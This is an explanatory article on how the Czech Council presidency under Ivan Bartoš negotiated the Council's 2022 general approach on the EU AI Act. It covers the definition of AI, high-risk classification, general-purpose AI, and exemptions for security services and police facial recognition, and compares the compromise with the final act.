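# Ivan Bartoš and the Czech Council presidency's compromise on the EU AI Act

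## Who is Ivan Bartoš, and how did the Czech presidency reach a deal on the AI Act?

Ivan Bartoš (born 1980) is a Czech politician who led the Czech Pirate Party for most of the years between 2009 and 2024. As Deputy Prime Minister for Digitalisation, he chaired the meeting on 6 December 2022 at which European Union governments agreed a common position on the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission had proposed the act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024.

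Bartoš chaired the ministers' meetings because Czechia held the presidency of the Council of the European Union, which passes to a different member state every six months, from July to December 2022. In the Council, ministers of the member states amend and adopt EU laws jointly with the European Parliament. The country holding the presidency chairs the meetings and drafts compromises. That December, the ministers adopted a "general approach" on the AI Act, the Council's mandate for negotiating the final law with the Parliament. Czech diplomats had written the last four versions of the text, building on drafts by Slovenia and France.

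### From the IT industry into government

Bartoš studied information studies and librarianship at the Faculty of Arts of Charles University in Prague, with an exchange stay at the University of New Orleans. Profiles disagree about the subject of his doctorate. The news outlet POLITICO reported in June 2022 that it was information studies, while CEPA, a Washington think tank, wrote that he had a Ph.D. in computer science and had specialised in databases. Information studies is more likely, since he trained at a faculty of arts. Databases are a normal topic in that field, so CEPA may have described his work correctly but misnamed the degree subject. Before politics, according to CEPA, he was a software engineer and executive at companies including T-Mobile and the online recruitment business Monster Worldwide.

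The Czech Pirates belong to an international movement that began as a protest against copyright law. Bartoš helped found the party and became its chairman in October 2009. It won 0.8% of the vote in the 2010 national election, 2.66% in 2013 and 4.78% in the 2014 European election, each time short of the 5% a party needs for seats. He resigned as chairman in June 2014 and returned in 2016. A year later the party won 10.8% of the vote and 22 of the 200 seats in the Chamber of Deputies, making it the chamber's third-largest party. Bartoš then chaired the chamber's committee on public administration and regional development. CEPA credits him with influencing the "Digital Constitution", a law meant to digitise Czech public services.

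In December 2021 he joined Petr Fiala's government as Minister of Regional Development and Deputy Prime Minister for Digitalisation. His position was weak because the Pirates were a small partner in the coalition, and his party colleague Markéta Gregorová told POLITICO that the other parties were pushing much of the Pirates' agenda aside. POLITICO thought him an odd choice for "honest broker", the neutral role a presidency has to play, because he had made his name at home by calling Czech politicians superficial and incompetent. Gregorová, who was not a neutral source, disagreed and described him as accommodating and persuasive.

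### How the act is built, and what a presidency can do

The AI Act sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, in which an authority or a company rates people by their behaviour. Companies may sell high-risk systems only if these meet requirements on matters such as data, documentation and human oversight. Annex III of the act lists many of the high-risk uses, including recruitment and policing. For some other systems, the act requires only transparency. For example, people who chat with a bot on a website must be told that it is one. The act places few new obligations on all other systems, which include most of the software that people use daily.

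Under this design, a broad definition of AI brings ordinary software under the law, and a loosely worded Annex III classifies harmless tools as high-risk. Governments spent much of 2022 arguing about both the definition and the annex.

Such arguments pass through three levels in the Council. Officials from the member states go through the text in a working party, which for the AI Act was the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society. The member states' ambassadors in Brussels then discuss it in a committee called Coreper. Finally, the ministers responsible for telecommunications and digital policy adopt the result at a meeting called the Telecom Council.

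The presidency guides negotiations at every level but cannot dictate their outcome. CEPA wrote that Bartoš and the Czechs "cannot impose their policy positions" and that their influence lay in setting the agenda and leading the negotiations. Biometric Update's *Czech presidency hopes to shape AI Act, delist biometric categorization as high-risk* made the same distinction between imposing a policy and shaping a law by brokering compromises. In practice, the presidency also writes the next compromise text after each round of comments, and the other governments react to its wording.

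### From the Slovenian draft to the Czech text

Czechia inherited a partly negotiated AI Act from three earlier presidencies, according to the ambassadors' note to ministers of 25 November 2022, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Portugal held the first meetings and workshops in the spring of 2021. Slovenia redrafted Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, which contain the definition of AI, the prohibitions and the high-risk list. It also held an informal half-day meeting of telecom ministers solely on the AI Act. France rewrote the rest, Articles 8 to 85 and Annexes IV to IX, and presented the first complete compromise text on 17 June 2022, two weeks before its presidency ended.

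The Czechs had their own paper ready the same day, the Council of the EU's *Options paper for the policy orientation debate on the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), to prepare for a working party debate on 5 July. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist who obtained the paper for the news site EURACTIV, reported that it named four issues on which the presidency wanted directions before drafting anything: the definition of AI, the classification of high-risk systems, governance and national security.

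For the first three, the paper listed options. Many governments thought the definition of AI was so broad that it might cover simple software. Governments could keep the Commission's wording, adopt the French version, which added references to learning, reasoning and modelling, or narrow the definition. The narrower definition would cover either machine learning alone or machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, meaning systems that reason from facts and rules that people have encoded.

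On high-risk systems, the cautious option was to leave the French list unchanged. Governments could also add, delete or reword individual uses. Another option was to keep the list and also have providers (the companies that develop a system and put it on the market) check their own products against general criteria of significant risk. Or the law could treat fully automated decisions as high-risk by default, and systems that inform a human decision as high-risk only if their output substantially influenced that decision.

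Some governments raised the governance question because they feared they lacked the staff and expertise to enforce the act. The mildest option was EU support through shared testing facilities and a pool of experts. Another was to strengthen the AI Board, where national authorities coordinate. The most far-reaching option would have let the Commission open investigations itself in exceptional cases, and the Czechs warned about its practical and financial consequences.

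The second compromise text followed within fifteen days of the debate. According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Czech Presidency of EU Council wants to review European Commission’s*, the presidency was to present it to the working party on 20 July. The text adopted the narrower definition of AI, with both machine learning and knowledge-based approaches, an additional test for high-risk systems and a stronger board, all recognisable from the options the presidency had given governments. It also clarified the exclusion of national security, which a majority of member states had welcomed. Asking governments to choose first had presumably shown the Czechs where agreement was possible, and most of the later drafting refined these choices. Governments had until 2 September to comment.

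The working party discussed the third text on 22 and 29 September. The presidency then asked delegations for written comments only "on the points they felt most strongly about", according to the cover note to the fourth text, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) of 19 October. It also spoke to governments one by one. Many of the resulting changes were tiny. For example, an AI system now had to operate with "elements" of autonomy instead of "a certain level" of it. Other changes reversed earlier decisions. Some uses of AI in insurance returned to the high-risk list, although CEPA had reported in the summer that Bartoš wanted to exempt the pricing of insurance policies.

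Two days before the fourth text appeared, a coalition of civil society organisations wrote to Bartoš by name and to his fellow ministers. In their letter, Fair Trials' *Ensure fundamental rights protections in the Council position on the AI Act* (2022), they complained of "serious shortcomings" and built on demands that 123 organisations had made a year earlier.

Two more working party meetings, on 25 October and 8 November, and a last round of written remarks led to the final version. On 18 November the ambassadors in Coreper unanimously endorsed the text and agreed to send it unchanged to the ministers, who would make the formal decision. Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* treated that day as the adoption, which has caused some confusion about the date.

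The employers' federation BusinessEurope (2022) acknowledged good progress over the six months and praised the work on the definition of AI and on high-risk systems, but believed that "more could have been done if time allowed".

### The meeting of 6 December 2022

Bartoš chaired the Telecom Council meeting in Brussels, according to the agenda in the Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications)* (2022). Ministers unanimously approved the general approach on the AI Act in public session. The minutes, the Council of the EU's *Návrh zápisu z jednání* (2023), refer to the same document that the ambassadors had sent to the ministers, so the ministers changed nothing in the text and the negotiations had finished before the meeting began.

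The Czechs won unanimous support, although EU rules required only a qualified majority, which takes 55% of the member states with 65% of the population. Germany put a statement in the minutes saying that it supported the text but saw room for improvement, and referred to written comments it had sent on 8 November. Austria voted in favour "in the spirit of a general compromise" (the minutes are in Czech), but its statement of several pages listed objections on data protection, consumer protection and biometric identification. Both governments asked for their points to be discussed again in the trilogues, the talks in which Council, Parliament and Commission settle a final law.

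The official summary of the debate is a poor guide to what the ministers said. The Council of the EU's *Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council (Telecommunications), 6 December 2022* (2022) reports that they praised a balanced compromise that preserves "the delicate balance between the protection of fundamental rights" and the uptake of AI. Bartoš used almost the same words in a statement quoted that day in EURACTIV's *EU countries adopt a common position on Artificial Intelligence rulebook* (2022). The wording seems to be the presidency's standard formula, so it is weak evidence of what the ministers, or Bartoš himself, thought. The summary adds that ministers hoped the act, as the first of its kind, could set a standard for the rest of the world.

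The Dutch ministers Adriaansens and van Huffelen (2022), in *Verslag formele Telecomraad 6 december 2022*, told their parliament that all member states had expressed satisfaction but that some had named points for the trilogues. These included the definition of AI, the limits of the high-risk categories (insurance again) and the burden on small companies. The Netherlands welcomed the right to complain about breaches of the act and a duty for certain users of high-risk systems to register them. It had also asked for a duty to notify citizens about high-risk systems, but the final text left that out. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner present, argued that a stable legal framework would help investment in European AI.

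At the same meeting, the Council also unanimously agreed a general approach on a European digital identity. The proposal would give people a wallet on their phone to prove who they are or show a driving licence or diploma to authorities and companies across the EU. Some countries again had regrets. Denmark thought the required level of security was disproportionate for most uses and feared that citizens would have to wait for their wallets or buy expensive phones. The Netherlands failed to get an explicit ban on trading in data about a wallet's use. Two other large proposals, the Data Act on access to industrial data and the Cyber Resilience Act on the security of connected products, had only reached the progress report stage, and Czechia left them to the Swedish presidency.

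In the presidency's press release, the Czech Presidency of the Council of the EU's *EU ministers for digitalisation meet in Brussels* (2022), Bartoš credited the unanimous agreement on both laws to "the excellent work of our diplomats". *Česko v digitální Evropě* (2022), a Czech government newsletter of 20 December, likewise credited Czech diplomats with negotiating the AI Act compromise and Bartoš with chairing the meeting that approved it. The newsletter came from the government's European digital agenda unit, which had the most reason to play up the minister's part because its head, Jan Míča, was Bartoš's main adviser on EU affairs. The Council's own papers name no individual drafters and attribute each text to the Czech presidency.

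## What did the compromise change in the rules, and how did it treat general-purpose AI?

The Council's text narrowed the definition of AI, which left more ordinary software outside the AI Act, and added a test that let companies keep some Annex III systems out of the high-risk category. But it also expanded the Act by adding rules for general-purpose AI, which the Commission had not proposed to regulate.

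### The definition of AI

The Commission had defined AI as software that uses any technique listed in an annex to the law. The annex covered machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, and statistical methods such as Bayesian estimation. France revised the definition, but Agence Europe reported that several governments still found it "too broad and ambiguous".

The Czech presidency deleted the annex. The version that ministers adopted defines an AI system as one that operates with "elements of autonomy" and infers how to achieve given objectives using machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based approaches, or both. Recital 6, part of the law's explanatory preamble, accordingly excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so a payroll program that deducts a fixed percentage from every salary does not count. The definition still covers expert systems, a typical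 knowledge-based approach.

The change to the definition was smaller than it looked, because statistical methods lost their own category but the recitals counted "statistical techniques for learning and inference" as machine learning. The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text for Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) gave Bayesian estimation as the example in July. By the September draft the Czechs had added logistic regression, which banks have used for decades and which is a standard way to estimate the probability of, say, a loan default from a few facts about the borrower. According to Biometric Update, the Netherlands was the only vocal opponent at the July meeting, where its representative thought the new definition was not concrete enough.

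The final act's definition of an AI system no longer names techniques. It describes a machine-based system that works with varying levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment and infers from its input how to generate outputs. Machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches moved to a recital, along with the exclusion of systems based purely on human-written rules. The final act also kept the idea of inference, which the Czechs had taken from the French draft.

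### The filter for high-risk systems

The Commission's proposal classed any system intended for a use on the Annex III list as high-risk. Under the Czech draft of July 2022, a listed system would be high-risk only if its output took effect immediately, without human review, or if it was more than an accessory to a human decision.

The adopted Article 6(3) dropped the criterion of immediate effect. A listed system was high-risk unless its output was "purely accessory" to the action or decision and therefore unlikely to create a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Commission had one year from the act's entry into force to specify, in implementing acts, when this would be the case. (The Commission adopts such detailed rules after a law has passed, under the supervision of a committee of member states.)

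Recital 32 gave document management and translation for information as examples of accessory uses. Profiling, the automated evaluation of people's characteristics, would typically not count as accessory. In recruitment, software that translates a foreign applicant's CV would probably escape the high-risk rules, but software that scores applicants would not, even if a manager makes the final choice. A tool that sorts CVs by years of experience is harder to classify, because a busy recruiter may never read the CVs at the end of the list.

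The final act kept the filter but made its conditions more precise. A listed system can avoid the high-risk classification if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects deviations from earlier decisions without replacing human assessment, or does preparatory work. Listed systems that profile people are always high-risk. Companies that use the exemption must document their reasoning. The act also replaced the implementing acts with guidelines from the Commission. Lehtmets (2026) reported that the Commission published a draft of these guidelines on 19 May 2026, almost two years after the act entered into force.

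### What the text added for affected people

The Commission had proposed banning social scoring by public authorities. The Council's text extended the ban to private companies, where the score leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. A landlord who rejects tenants because of a score calculated from their social media posts might fall under this ban. The Council also widened the ban on AI that exploits vulnerable people to include people in a difficult social or economic situation.

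Article 52(2a) required organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. The Commission's proposal already contained this duty, combined with a similar one for biometric categorisation. The Council of the EU said only that the separate paragraph "puts emphasis" on it.

The compromise added a right for any person or organisation with reason to suspect a breach to complain to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the act. They could expect the authority to follow its complaints procedure, but the text did not guarantee a particular outcome or compensation. All these provisions survived in some form in the final act, which went further at the Parliament's urging and banned most emotion recognition in workplaces and schools.

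### Insurance as a test of the presidency's influence

Bartoš reportedly wanted to exempt three uses of AI that were then on the high-risk list, according to CEPA's *How a Ponytailed, Dreadlocked Czech May Reshape EU Tech Policy*, which relied on POLITICO. They were insurance pricing, programs that check travel documents and programs that help cut pollution. In the consolidated French draft of June, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), the insurance entry covered "premium setting, underwritings and claims assessments" for every kind of policy.

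Pollution control and travel documents came off the high-risk list and stayed off, but the Czechs' October draft put some insurance uses back, so they must have removed insurance at some point after June. PYMNTS (2022) described the subject as heated and reported that a November change limited the entry to risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. Small firms that built such systems to sell their own policies were exempt.

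Whether this was a defeat for Bartoš depends on which earlier draft the compromise is compared with. The ambassadors' note lists life and health insurance as an addition because the Commission's proposal had no insurance entry. Compared with the French draft, however, the Czech text removed car and home insurance and all claims assessment from the high-risk list. The presidency got much of what its minister reportedly wanted, but it could not keep the whole sector off the list against opposition from other governments. The two deletions do not prove his personal influence, since other governments may have wanted them too.

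William Vidonja of Insurance Europe, the industry's federation, complained in Insurance Business' *The EU's AI Act* that insurance was the only sector the Council had added without a proper impact assessment, apart from a limited case in digital infrastructure. He had a point, since the Commission's assessment had accompanied a list that did not include insurance. The Council justified the addition by saying that badly designed systems could exclude people from cover or discriminate against them.

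The entry on life and health insurance survived in the final act, without the exemption for small firms. In 2026 it was still unclear how widely it would apply. In *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*, a summary for Europe's actuaries, Hadjistyllis (2026) wrote that the Commission's guidelines would decide whether life and health pricing models fall under the act. Many of these models use regression, so the long-running argument over where statistics ends and AI begins matters a great deal to insurers.

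### General-purpose AI before the Czech draft

The act classifies AI mostly by its intended purpose, which works well for a program that grades exams, but a language model that can grade exams, write advertisements and summarise court files has no single intended purpose. Under the Commission's proposal, its developer could sell it without meeting any high-risk requirement. Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU Can Take on General Purpose AI* called this "a major loophole" for some of the world's most powerful technology companies.

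Slovenia made the gap explicit in an Article 52a. Selling a general-purpose system did not by itself bring it under the act. Whoever adapted the system to a regulated purpose became the provider and took on all of a provider's duties. Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told the New Statesman that the proposals "dumped all the effort and liability on small downstream deployers". She argued that these companies, which build on someone else's model, probably can't inspect or repair it.

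France reversed course in May 2022 with a draft, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), that deleted Article 52a and introduced Articles 4a to 4c. A general-purpose system that might be used as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, had to directly meet some of the high-risk requirements, namely those on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, instructions for users, and accuracy and cybersecurity. France left out automatic logging and human oversight, presumably because they depend on how a customer eventually uses the system. It also exempted small and medium-sized companies.

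### What the Czechs changed

The Czech presidency kept the three articles but no longer applied the requirements for general-purpose AI directly. Under its September 2022 version, the Commission would first have to "specify and adapt" the requirements in an implementing act, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The Commission would have 18 months from the AI Act's entry into force to do this. Providers would not have to meet them until the implementing act applied, so any delay by the Commission would also delay the providers' obligations.

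On paper, the Czech version was broader than the French one because it referred to all the high-risk requirements, including logging and human oversight. But nobody could know what it would require, because the Commission could adapt every item. There was a reasonable case for waiting, since officials had designed the requirements for products with a known use, and it was hard to say what "representative" training data would mean for a system with thousands of uses. However, waiting also moved the most difficult decision out of the law and into implementing acts, over which the Parliament has no veto. The Council of the EU noted with approval that member states would "keep the final say".

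According to Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act*, the provisions did not change between late September and their adoption in December. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, twelve days after the ambassadors had settled the text and six days before the ministers met. The ministers therefore approved rules written before ChatGPT made general-purpose AI a public issue. The definition would still have covered ChatGPT, because it included any system that its provider intends for "generally applicable functions" and listed question answering and translation as examples.

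### Articles 4a to 4c

Under Article 4a, general-purpose systems had to comply only with Article 4b, the prohibitions, the transparency rules and a few other provisions. This applied even if the provider sold a pre-trained model and left the customer to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular task). The definition of general-purpose AI also covered open-source systems.

The duties in Article 4b applied to any general-purpose system that "may be used" for a high-risk purpose, whether or not anyone used it that way. Besides meeting the adapted requirements, a provider had to register the system, monitor it after sale, correct faults and attach the EU's CE conformity mark. It could check compliance without an outside auditor, but had to keep the documentation available to authorities for ten years. It also had to give companies building high-risk products on its system the information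 they needed to comply. The paragraph requiring this also protected trade secrets, and the Commission could settle the details of the cooperation in implementing acts.

Article 4c exempted providers from Article 4b if they explicitly excluded all high-risk uses in the instructions or accompanying information. They had to do so in good faith, and the exclusion was not justified if they had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Providers that detected or learned of misuse had to take necessary and proportionate measures to stop it.

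This exemption came from the French, and the Czechs tightened it in one respect: France had required action only against "statistically significant trends" of misuse, but under the Czech wording a single known case could be enough. The good-faith condition remained difficult to interpret. A strict reading would disqualify almost every popular language model, because all developers have reason to think that someone will misuse their model, while a loose reading might require only one sentence in the terms of use.

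### An example: a language model in a CV-screening tool

Suppose a large company sells access to a language model, and a small software firm builds it into a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is high-risk because recruitment is on the Annex III list and the ranking is more than accessory to the hiring decision. Under Article 23a of the Council's text, the small firm is the tool's provider and must meet all the high-risk requirements.

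Once the implementing act applies, Article 4b applies to the large company unless it has excluded high-risk uses. The company then has to assess the model's risks, document how the model works and register it. The small firm can demand the information it needs, for example about the training data, to check whether the tool disadvantages women or older applicants.

If the large company's terms of use forbid recruitment and every other high-risk purpose, none of Article 4b applies, not even the duty to share information. If the small firm ignores the terms, it still has all its own duties but cannot demand help with them under Article 4b. If the large company finds out, it must act against the misuse, perhaps by closing the firm's account. This would be much harder if the model were open-source and the firm had already downloaded it. If the large company had been advertising the model to recruiters,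 it could hardly claim good faith.

### What industry and critics wanted

Four days after the September draft, ten industry associations asked the EU to leave general-purpose AI out of the act. BSA, the software industry's association, coordinated their statement, which warned of "virtually impossible and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI" and of severe damage to open-source development (BSA, 2022). The argument about low-risk AI had some force against Article 4b, which covered systems because of what customers might do with them. It was weaker against the text as a whole, because Article 4c let any company avoid the obligations by giving up high-risk customers.

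Industry valued that option. A year later, around fifteen associations, again including BSA, asked negotiators to let developers prohibit high-risk uses, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

Critics attacked this option. Sarah Myers West, Timnit Gebru and others argued in an AI Now Institute policy brief, *GPAI Is High Risk, Should Not Be Excluded From EU AI Act*, that developers should not be able to shed responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. The brief, which had more than 50 signatories, warned that smaller companies using the model would then have to deal with risks that originated in it, without the access or resources to do so. The CV example supports this argument, at least when the small firm ignores the terms. If firms followed the terms, the exclusion would improve safety by keeping the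 model out of high-risk products. The brief also praised the Council's definition of general-purpose AI as a good example to follow because it covered far more than chatbots.

### What replaced Articles 4a to 4c

None of the three articles became law. In 2023 the Parliament demanded duties for "foundation models", the large models on which companies build many products. The Council of the EU (2023) still listed the subject among the open political issues for the fifth trilogue that December. The negotiators eventually regulated the model directly, separately from the systems that companies build with it.

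Under the 2024 act, providers of general-purpose AI models must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law
- publish a summary of the content they used for training

Providers of models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm, must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The act presumes such risk when training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold that only very large models exceed. A model's size and capabilities therefore matter more than under the Council's text, where the only test was whether someone might use a system for a high-risk purpose.

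The final act is more lenient towards open-source developers than the Council's text was. The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from the last days of the talks, includes an exemption for them. Under the final act, they need not provide technical documentation or information for downstream companies unless their model poses systemic risk. They must still have a copyright policy and provide a summary of their training data.

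The large company in the CV example can no longer avoid its duties by forbidding use in recruitment in its terms of use, because those duties apply to the model however customers use it. Article 25, on responsibilities along the supply chain, keeps a small part of Article 4c. If a provider has clearly ruled out changing its AI system into a high-risk one, it does not have to give documentation to a company that does so anyway.

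The duties for new models have applied since August 2025, half a year before the Czech deadline for the implementing act would have expired. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the act in July 2026. According to the Council of the EU (2026), one issue in those negotiations was how the Commission's AI Office and national authorities should share supervision when one company develops both the model and the system built on it. The amended act contains an Article 4a on using sensitive personal data to detect bias, which is unrelated to the Council's Article 4a of 2022.

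## How far did the compromise exempt the police, the military and the security services?

The Council's text excluded AI for defence and national security from the AI Act. The police remained subject to it, but with wide exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition and lighter duties than most other users of high-risk systems.

### Defence and national security

The Commission had excluded only AI developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Slovenia proposed excluding national security in November 2021, according to *The EU AI Act and fundamental rights*, an analysis by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups. The Czech presidency's October 2022 draft widened the exemptions again, according to Biometric Update's *New compromise on AI Act redefines biometric recognition conditions*.

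The adopted Article 2(3) excluded AI systems "if and insofar" as anyone sold or used them for military, defence or national security activities. The exclusion applied to any type of organisation, so it covered a private contractor analysing satellite images for an army as well as the army.

Recital -12a tied the exclusion to the purpose of each use. If an army lends a surveillance drone to the police for a football match, the act applies during the match, and the police must make sure the drone complies. A company that sells the same face-matching software to the police and to an intelligence service has to meet the act's requirements, but the intelligence service does not. A product made for civilian use is exempt whenever a security service uses it for national security.

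The Council of the EU based this exemption on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. For military uses, it added that public international law was a more appropriate framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

The compromise text never defined national security. It classed the prevention of threats to "public security" as law enforcement, which the act still covered. Police who scan a demonstration to prevent a riot would therefore have to follow the act, while an intelligence service that scans the same crowd for extremists would not. The government would decide, at least at first, whether an operation counted as law enforcement or national security.

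The rights groups that wrote to Bartoš in October 2022 feared that governments would exploit the national security exemption. They warned of mass surveillance without safeguards "whenever 'national security' grounds are invoked" in a letter that AlgorithmWatch, one of the eleven signatories, published as *Civil society open letter demands to ensure fundamental rights protections*. The groups wanted the Act to exclude only systems outside the scope of EU law, which would have let the courts set the limits.

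The EU's Court of Justice has already set some limits on what governments can exempt from EU law on national security grounds. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, says in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) that the exclusion contradicts rulings from 2020 and 2022 on telecoms companies that stored customer data for national security. Under those rulings, private companies doing such work remain subject to EU law. *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability* (Tech Policy Press) adds that a government needs "sufficiently concrete circumstances" to justify indiscriminate storage, and then only for a limited period.

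These rulings weaken the claim that the Treaty required such a broad exclusion. They don't settle whether the exclusion is lawful, because EU legislators may decline to regulate something they could regulate. Other laws still apply. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that an exemption from the act does not make a practice legal, since national constitutions also protect fundamental rights.

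The final act kept the exclusion almost unchanged. It added the word "exclusively", so the article itself, and not just a recital, now makes clear that the act covers systems with mixed purposes.

### Live facial recognition by the police

Article 5(1)(d) banned the police, and anyone acting on their behalf, from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces. In practice this mostly means cameras that compare people's faces with a database as they walk past. Stations, shops and stadiums counted as public even if people needed a ticket, but prisons and border control areas did not.

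The police could still use such systems when "strictly necessary" for one of these purposes:

- searching for specific potential victims of crime
- preventing a specific and substantial threat to critical infrastructure or to people's life, health or physical safety, or preventing a terrorist attack
- finding or identifying a person in connection with an offence on the European arrest warrant list that carries a maximum sentence of at least three years, or another specific offence that carries at least five

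The arrest warrant list covers 32 types of offence, from murder to fraud. The thresholds refer to the maximum sentence the law allows, so the police could look for someone who would probably never go to prison.

The Council's text mostly widened these purposes, although the Council said that it had clarified them, and Pingen's (2023) legal summary, *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*, described the change in the same way. The Commission's proposal had required threats to be imminent, had not mentioned health or critical infrastructure, and had no five-year category. It had also limited the last purpose to perpetrators and suspects. The Council's article referred to "a natural person", which, read literally, could include a witness, although the recital still mentioned only perpetrators and suspects.

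Each use needed prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority, which had to find it necessary and proportionate. Each use also had to be limited in time, place and the people concerned. In urgent cases the police could start without authorisation, but they had to request it during the use and stop at once if it was refused. The Council was stricter here than the Commission, which would have let them ask afterwards. A national law also had to permit the use, and a country could decide not to pass one or to allow only some of the purposes.

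The ban did not cover searches of older recordings, which were classed as high-risk instead. It also did not cover authorities with tasks other than policing, or private companies unless they worked for the police. For example, the ban did not apply to a supermarket that scanned customers' faces for known shoplifters, though the supermarket had to comply with data protection law and the high-risk rules.

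### An example: a suspect at a railway station

Suppose the police expect a man suspected of trafficking in stolen cars to pass through a city's main station at the weekend, and they want to use the station's cameras to search for his face. The station is a public place and the search would be live, so the ban applies unless an exception does. Trafficking in stolen vehicles is on the arrest warrant list. If the maximum sentence under national law is three years or more, and national law permits live facial recognition for this offence, the police can apply to a judge for permission.

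The judge would have to consider whether the police could arrest the wanted man at home instead, and how the scanning would affect the thousands of other people in the station. A reasonable authorisation might cover one station for one weekend, with only his photograph in the database. If the police learned that his train was arriving in ten minutes, they could switch the system on and apply for authorisation while it was running. If the judge refused, they would have to switch it off, but Article 5 did not require them to delete what they had collected.

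Under the final act, the request would fail because trafficking in stolen cars is not among the 16 types of serious crime, such as terrorism, murder and armed robbery, that replaced the arrest warrant list. The act also raised the threshold to a maximum sentence of at least four years. If the request concerned an armed robber, the police would first have to assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. In an emergency, they would have 24 hours to request authorisation and would have to delete the data if it were refused.

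The final act also restored the word "imminent" for threats to life and safety, and limited searches for victims to missing persons and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The police could still search the station's recordings for the car trafficker later, even though the offence does not have to be serious. This search now generally needs authorisation within 48 hours, which the Council's text did not require.

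### The high-risk list and the lighter duties

The Council removed three uses from the high-risk list: police detection of deepfakes, crime analytics (searching large datasets for hidden patterns and connections) and checks on whether travel documents are genuine. Some of these tools might have remained high-risk, because the list still included police systems that evaluate the reliability of evidence or profile people. None of the three returned as a separate entry in the final act.

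In July 2022 the Czechs had also taken biometric categorisation systems off the high-risk list, according to Biometric Update. These systems sort people into groups by their faces or other physical features. The final act classes many of them as high-risk and bans some that infer, for example, religion or sexual orientation.

For systems that stayed on the list, the police and often the migration authorities received exemptions from several duties:

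| Duty | Exemption in the Council's text | Final act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two people must confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it | Art. 14(5): not for police, border or asylum work if EU or national law considers it disproportionate | Kept |
| Public bodies must register their use of high-risk systems in a public EU database | Arts. 29(5a) and 51: not for police, border, immigration or asylum authorities | They register in a section closed to the public |
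| A system needs a conformity assessment, or special permission, before use | Art. 47(1a): in emergencies the police can start first and request permission during or after use | Kept |
| Users report risks, and providers collect data on performance | Arts. 29(4) and 61(2): not for "sensitive operational data" of the police | Kept, with a definition |
| People must learn that a system is reading their emotions or categorising them | Art. 52(2) and (2a): not if the law permits the system for fighting crime | Kept |
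| People must consent to tests in real conditions | Art. 54a(4): not in police tests if asking would make the test impossible and the test does not harm them | Kept, with a duty to delete the data |

The Council justified these changes by citing the "specificities" of police work, the need for flexibility and the confidentiality of operational data. A public entry about a surveillance tool could warn the people under investigation, which justified some secrecy but not leaving the police out of the database entirely. A closed section, like the one in the final act, was an obvious alternative.

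Statewatch's *EU*, a civil liberties organisation's report on the September draft, asked what "sensitive operational data" meant and whether the term also covered the algorithms that process the data. The Council's text did not specify either. The final act limits the term to data whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings.

Most of these duties do not apply yet. GDN Online reported that governments and lawmakers had agreed to postpone the high-risk rules on biometrics and law enforcement from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

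### Which governments wanted the changes?

Maggiore and colleagues analysed more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' meetings. On 18 November 2022, the day the ambassadors endorsed the text, France's representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". At a later meeting, eight countries, including Czechia, supported the French position. That support is weak evidence of what Czechia wanted during its presidency, when its diplomats were supposed to be neutral.

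Germany pushed for more freedom for the police and migration authorities. AlgorithmWatch's *EU* (2022) traced this to the interior ministry, citing sources in government and parliament, and noted that such exemptions appeared soon afterwards in the draft of 19 October. Germany was probably not the only cause of the exemptions. The rights groups had complained about the registration exemption in their letter two days before that draft, and the exception for operational data was already in the September draft.

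In the final negotiations of November 2023, France, Italy, Hungary and four other countries wanted a longer list of crimes for which live facial recognition could be used. Czechia, Ireland and Finland argued against a complete ban on predictive policing software, which forecasts who will commit a crime. The Council's 2022 text had treated this software as high-risk. The final act bans such predictions only when they are based solely on profiling or personality traits.

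### What the rights groups objected to

In their letter, the groups demanded a ban on remote biometric identification by anyone, both live and on recordings. They also wanted bans on AI lie detectors in migration control, predictive policing and emotion recognition. They feared that the narrower definition of AI would exempt simple but harmful systems such as SyRI, a Dutch program that created risk profiles with a spreadsheet and a script. They also opposed the filter for "purely accessory" systems, because companies would judge their own products. One of their demands, an assessment of fundamental rights before public bodies use high-risk AI, became law in a limited form.

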